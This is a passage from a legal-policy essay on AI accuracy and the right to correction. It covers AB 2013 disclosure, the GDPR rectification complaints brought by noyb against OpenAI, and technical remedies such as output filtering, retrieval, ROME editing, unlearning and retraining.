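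A state's most promising reply is that training isn't speech. Nobody reads a training collection from beginning to end, and the company assembling it is arguably just choosing materials for a product. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether training is speech. But xAI's argument about inputs would be much stronger against a quality standard than it is against AB 2013, because the purpose of barring a text from training for being wrong is to change the model's output.

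Narrower rules are easier to defend under the First Amendment than a general duty of truth for a general-purpose model. A requirement that a skin-cancer classifier work on darker skin regulates how a medical device performs, without requiring the manufacturer to hold any opinion. A state can also ban child sexual abuse material from training data, because the First Amendment doesn't protect such material. And the government has more freedom when it sets conditions for the AI it buys than when it tells every developer what to use.

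### Whether a summary lets outsiders check anything

Disclosure avoids most of this by leaving the judgment to outsiders. A legal fellow says in the Knight Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* that companies that build AI "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know". The argument doesn't require ordinary users to read the summaries, because journalists, researchers and corporate buyers can do so on their behalf.

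Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology gives the example of a Stanford study that found child sexual abuse material in datasets used to train AI. If developers had to name their datasets, the group argues, parents and regulators could find out which products were trained on the contaminated ones.

xAI objects that consumers care how a model performs and can't judge it from a description of its data, while competitors have the expertise to exploit one. It is right that performance tests usually tell a buyer more, as the experiments on filtering and toxic text suggest. But xAI also calls datasets the "linchpin" of a model's success, and it can't easily maintain that such important information would be useful to rivals and to nobody else. Independent researchers have expertise too.

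California has the opposite problem, because the more its lawyers reassure the court that the summaries are high-level and expose no secrets, the harder it is to see how a parent or an illustrator could use one. A category such as "public internet data" would not reveal whether a contaminated dataset was among the sources. The EU's form at least calls for the names of large public datasets and the most-used web domains, though developers have left much of that out. AB 2013's requirement to disclose "the sources or owners of the datasets" could support something similar, but only if the Attorney General insisted on it and the Ninth Circuit allowed it.

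## Correcting what a model says about a person

California's summaries may show roughly where a model's training data came from, but they give a person no way to correct a false statement the model makes about her. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, includes a right to correction. It covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person, and it binds both private companies and public bodies.

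### Accuracy and rectification in the GDPR

The accuracy principle, in Article 5(1)(d), requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. How accurate the data must be depends on what the company uses them for, much as under OMB's guidelines.

Other articles turn the principle into individual rights. Article 15 lets a person see the data a company holds about her and learn where they came from. Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 17 lets her have data erased in some circumstances. The company normally has a month to answer. If it refuses, she can sue it or complain to a national data-protection authority, which can order a correction. Fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, as the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre notes.

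These rules suit ordinary records. A bank with the wrong birth date in a customer's file changes one field, and the error is gone. A language model has no such field. It generates each answer afresh from parameters that also produce all its other answers, so a developer who "corrects" it is really lowering the chance of a wrong answer. Suppose the model makes a particular false claim in a share $q$ of its answers about someone, and $n$ people ask. The chance that at least one of them reads the claim is

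$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 1 per cent and 100 people ask, that chance is 63 per cent. The GDPR doesn't specify how low $q$ would have to be.

### noyb's two complaints against OpenAI

noyb, a privacy group in Vienna founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, has tested these rights twice. It filed the first complaint with the Austrian authority in April 2024 on behalf of an unnamed public figure, who was Schrems himself, as he confirmed to Fortune (2024). ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to rectify or erase the date because it had no way to correct it. The company said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything else about him too. It also did not disclose what data it had processed about him or where they came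 from.

In the second case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. When he complained, OpenAI sent what noyb (2025) calls a "template-answer". In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it produced accurate results about him. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI responded that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models.

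No authority has decided either complaint. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the birth-date case, records that the Austrian authority tried conciliation and then concluded that it could not decide the case alone. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises companies with their main EU establishment there, passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's list of AI cases still showed it as pending two years and five months after filing.

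noyb tried to keep Holmen's complaint in Norway by directing it at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Dublin office mostly did sales work and did not control the model. The case went to Ireland anyway. Twenty months after filing, noyb listed it as pending, with no new entry in the log since June 2025.

A less famous complaint was resolved, and its outcome suggests what an ordinary person can expect. In June 2023 someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data wasn't indexed by person. It said it could search for an identifier such as an e-mail address, but that this wouldn't find every passage about somebody. It searched for the complainant's e-mail address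 and found nothing. It also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

The complainant had said in October 2024 that they were still dissatisfied, but they did not respond when the commission later invited them to object, so the commission treated the complaint as settled and withdrawn. This is awkward for the right to rectification, because a person can't ask a company to correct a passage that neither of them can find.

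Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over its handling of personal data. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it a year later. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged infringements.

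### Whether a model contains personal data

Regulators have also disagreed about whether a model contains any personal data to rectify. In July 2024 the data-protection authority of Hamburg published a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, which concluded that a language model stores none. A model's parameters encode statistical relations between tokens, and in the authority's view neither the tokens nor those relations identify anyone. On this view, nobody could demand rectification of the model itself, but people could still exercise their rights over an AI system's inputs, outputs and training data.

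The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different view that December in Opinion 28/2024. Ireland's authority had asked when a model counts as anonymous, and the board answered that authorities must decide case by case (EDPB, 2024). According to a passage quoted by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters and be extractable from them. The Law Society of Ireland's *Two can keep a secret* summarises the test: taking account of the means people could reasonably use, nobody should be able to extract personal data about people in the training set, and the model's answers should not relate to them.

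The board's approach is more convincing because models memorise more about some people than others. A model may have stored a politician's birth date, which may appear in thousands of training documents, but nothing about the politician's neighbour. If the model reliably reproduces the date, it has stored it in any practical sense, even if no single parameter contains it, just as a disk stores a photograph as a string of numbers.

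Later decisions haven't settled the matter. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice endorsed a relative approach, under which the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. In July 2026, the EDPB adopted this approach in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). A model could therefore count as personal data for a developer who can extract the facts in it but not for a customer who can't.

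Courts have split on a similar question in copyright cases. In November 2025 an English judge held that an image model was not an infringing copy because it didn't store the pictures it had trained on. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics by memorising them. The evidence may partly explain the difference, since the Munich plaintiffs could retrieve the lyrics with simple prompts.

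The dispute matters less for accuracy than it seems, because Holmen could object to the answer under either view. Hamburg accepts that people have rights over a model's output, and the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another July draft, applies the accuracy principle to personal data that a model is expected to produce. Under the board's view, an authority can also act on the model itself.

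Holmen's case raises a further difficulty because ChatGPT probably made up the murders. Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), point out that such inventions do not reproduce incorrect training data. They argue that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. Holmen has a strong case by that test, since the answer read like a news summary and contained his real name and town. But the training data may contain no false document to remove, which affects every remedy that works by changing that data.

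### Blocking the answer or supplying a source

The cheapest remedy is a filter that checks the model's output before the user sees it. OpenAI used one after Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023. ChatGPT had claimed that he went to prison for bribery that he had actually exposed. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it reached his name or one of a few others.

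A name filter reliably stops the false claim, but it also stops true statements about the same person and about anyone who shares the name. A developer could instead block only the combination of Holmen's name with a murder conviction. That would allow more true statements, but a paraphrase might get past it, and each new false claim would need its own rule. noyb objects that blocking leaves the false data in the system, where the GDPR still applies to it. This objection is fair if the model has memorised a wrong date, but it's harder to apply to a story that doesn't exist until the model writes it.

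Supplying a source through retrieval works better when a good source exists. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began searching the web for people's names. For Schrems, one reliable page with his birth date might be enough, and the operator could update it in minutes.

Private people are harder to help this way because there may be no page about them. Searches for Holmen now return many news stories that put his name next to the words "child murderer" to deny that he is one, and a careless summary could leave out the denial. Search also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model may still give the old answer in any product that uses it without search.

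### Editing and unlearning

A more direct remedy is to change the parameters. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called ROME that rewrites one fact at a time. It treats a layer of the model as a lookup table. The layer's matrix $W$ turns a vector $k$, which represents a subject such as a person's name, into a vector $v$, from which later layers work out facts about that subject. To attach a new value $v_*$ to the subject $k_*$, ROME replaces $W$ with

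$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the vectors the layer usually receives, and including it keeps the change to other subjects small.

Editing one fact in a model should also change the facts that depend on it. If an edit changes a person's birth date, the model should also change their age and whether they were old enough to vote in a given election. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that editing methods often failed to carry changes through to related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt did best in its tests, which is a reason to supply the model with a source rather than edit it.

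Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain material. A common method trains the model to do worse on the text it should forget while keeping its performance on other text. The model often passes a test immediately afterwards, but most of the evidence suggests that the information hasn't really gone.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on only some of those facts. The models also recovered the others, which were not in the retraining data and couldn't be inferred from it. For information learned in pretraining, this restored 88 per cent of the original accuracy, which shows that the unlearning had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

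Unlearned facts can also return without anyone trying to recover them. Developers often round a model's parameters to fewer digits (quantisation) so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83 per cent after their parameters were rounded to four bits. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that they often rounded to the same values as the original parameters.

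*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a more promising approach, which is to train a partly randomised copy of an unlearned model to imitate that model. The copy learned the unlearned model's visible behaviour, but much less of the knowledge that unlearning had suppressed without removing. In the paper's tests, the unlearning could be as durable as retraining on filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. That is still an enormous amount of computation to correct one person's date of birth.

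Hidden knowledge is a smaller problem for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, since users can't retrain the model or round its parameters. But the developer routinely does both, so an authority that accepted unlearning as a remedy would have to require a new test after every update. Unlearning is also a poor remedy for Holmen, because it could remove the correct details about his town and his sons, and the model could then generate new false ones.

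### Retraining from scratch

The surest way to remove a document's influence is to delete the document and retrain the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained without the hazardous biology still hadn't learned it after thousands of steps of further training on it. They held out far longer than models that had seen the material and were only trained to withhold it.

Retraining costs about the same whether the developer deletes one sentence or a million pages, because the model must be trained again on everything that remains. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, retraining costs about $8 million. Authorities are unlikely to consider this a "reasonable step" to correct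 a wrong birth date.

But developers train new models anyway, so they could collect corrections and apply them all to the next one at little extra cost. OpenAI in effect promised this to the Dutch complainant. The person would wait months, and the old model might remain in use, but developers could at least meet a deadline tied to the next training run.

noyb argues that Holmen can't be sure the output is completely erased unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. Even retraining wouldn't give him that certainty. A new model trained on flawless data about Norway could still combine a common kind of news story with a name it had rarely seen. The GDPR's accuracy principle can require the developer to test for this, but cleaner data alone won't prevent it.

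The EDPB's draft on scraping recommends that developers collect personal data from reliable sources, record the date and check random samples for factual accuracy, but it concedes that ensuring accuracy may be "difficult or even impossible" when sources are varied or unreliable. It also states that developers can't easily remove personal data from a trained model. For sensitive data, it recommends output filters first, with unlearning as a longer-term possibility.

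### Orders to destroy a model

Authorities can go further than any of this. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a law firm's summary, lists measures for unlawful processing, including temporary limits, erasing some or all of a dataset, and ordering retraining. The opinion also allows erasing the model itself, if proportionate.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has already ordered companies to destroy models. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and that it used some of the photos to develop its own face-recognition technology. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had built with those photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected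 from children without their parents' permission.

These orders penalise companies for how they obtained or kept data. Everalbum would have had to delete its models even if they had recognised faces perfectly. The orders are meant to stop a company from keeping the profit from unlawful collection after it has handed back the photos. They do not apply to a developer for lawfully collecting a page that contains a wrong birth date.

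The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the closest it has come to addressing inaccuracy. Rite Aid's face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the company used poor-quality images and failed to test the system's accuracy. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using such technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. But the FTC charged Rite Aid with unfairly exposing customers to harm through careless use of the system, which did not depend on a general duty to train on accurate data.

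Destroying the model would be far out of proportion to Schrems's complaint, because everyone would lose ChatGPT to correct one date. Destruction makes more sense when most of the model's training data were unlawful, as with a face-recognition system built on users' photos.

### An enforceable right and a request

On paper, the GDPR gives Schrems and Holmen nearly everything that the salt producers lacked under the Information Quality Act. It gives the right directly to the person the data describe, so a court doesn't have to guess whether lawmakers meant to create one. An independent authority can overrule the company's answer. The complainant can sue the company, and can also sue the authority if it leaves the complaint unattended for three months. Under the Information Quality Act, the agency judges its own publication, and a requester can appeal only to the same agency.

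In American law, the Privacy Act of 1974 gives people a similar but narrower right. They can ask a federal agency to amend an inaccurate record about them and sue if it refuses. Congress therefore knew how to write an enforceable right to correction long before it passed the Information Quality Act.

An individual right also avoids part of the problem that left so many public errors unreported. Schrems knows his own birthday, cares about it and can prove it with a passport, so no one has to weigh toxicology studies to settle the question. But Holmen found the false story only because he happened to ask about himself. If an employer or neighbour had asked about him instead, he might never have heard of it, and the next person to ask might have got a different answer.

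So far, the enforceable right hasn't been faster than the Act's request process. The noyb complaints have been pending for far longer than the 120 days that agencies have to answer a request, and the authority handling them has yet to say what rectifying a model requires. Part of the delay comes from disputes over which country is in charge, and a better procedure could shorten those. The technical question of how to rectify a model is harder, and a decision that only ordered OpenAI to "correct the model" wouldn't answer it.

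The GDPR's right to rectification is also limited to personal data. Holmen can use it to challenge a false claim that he was convicted of murder, but a farmer who gets a false answer about atrazine can't use it, because the error isn't about him.
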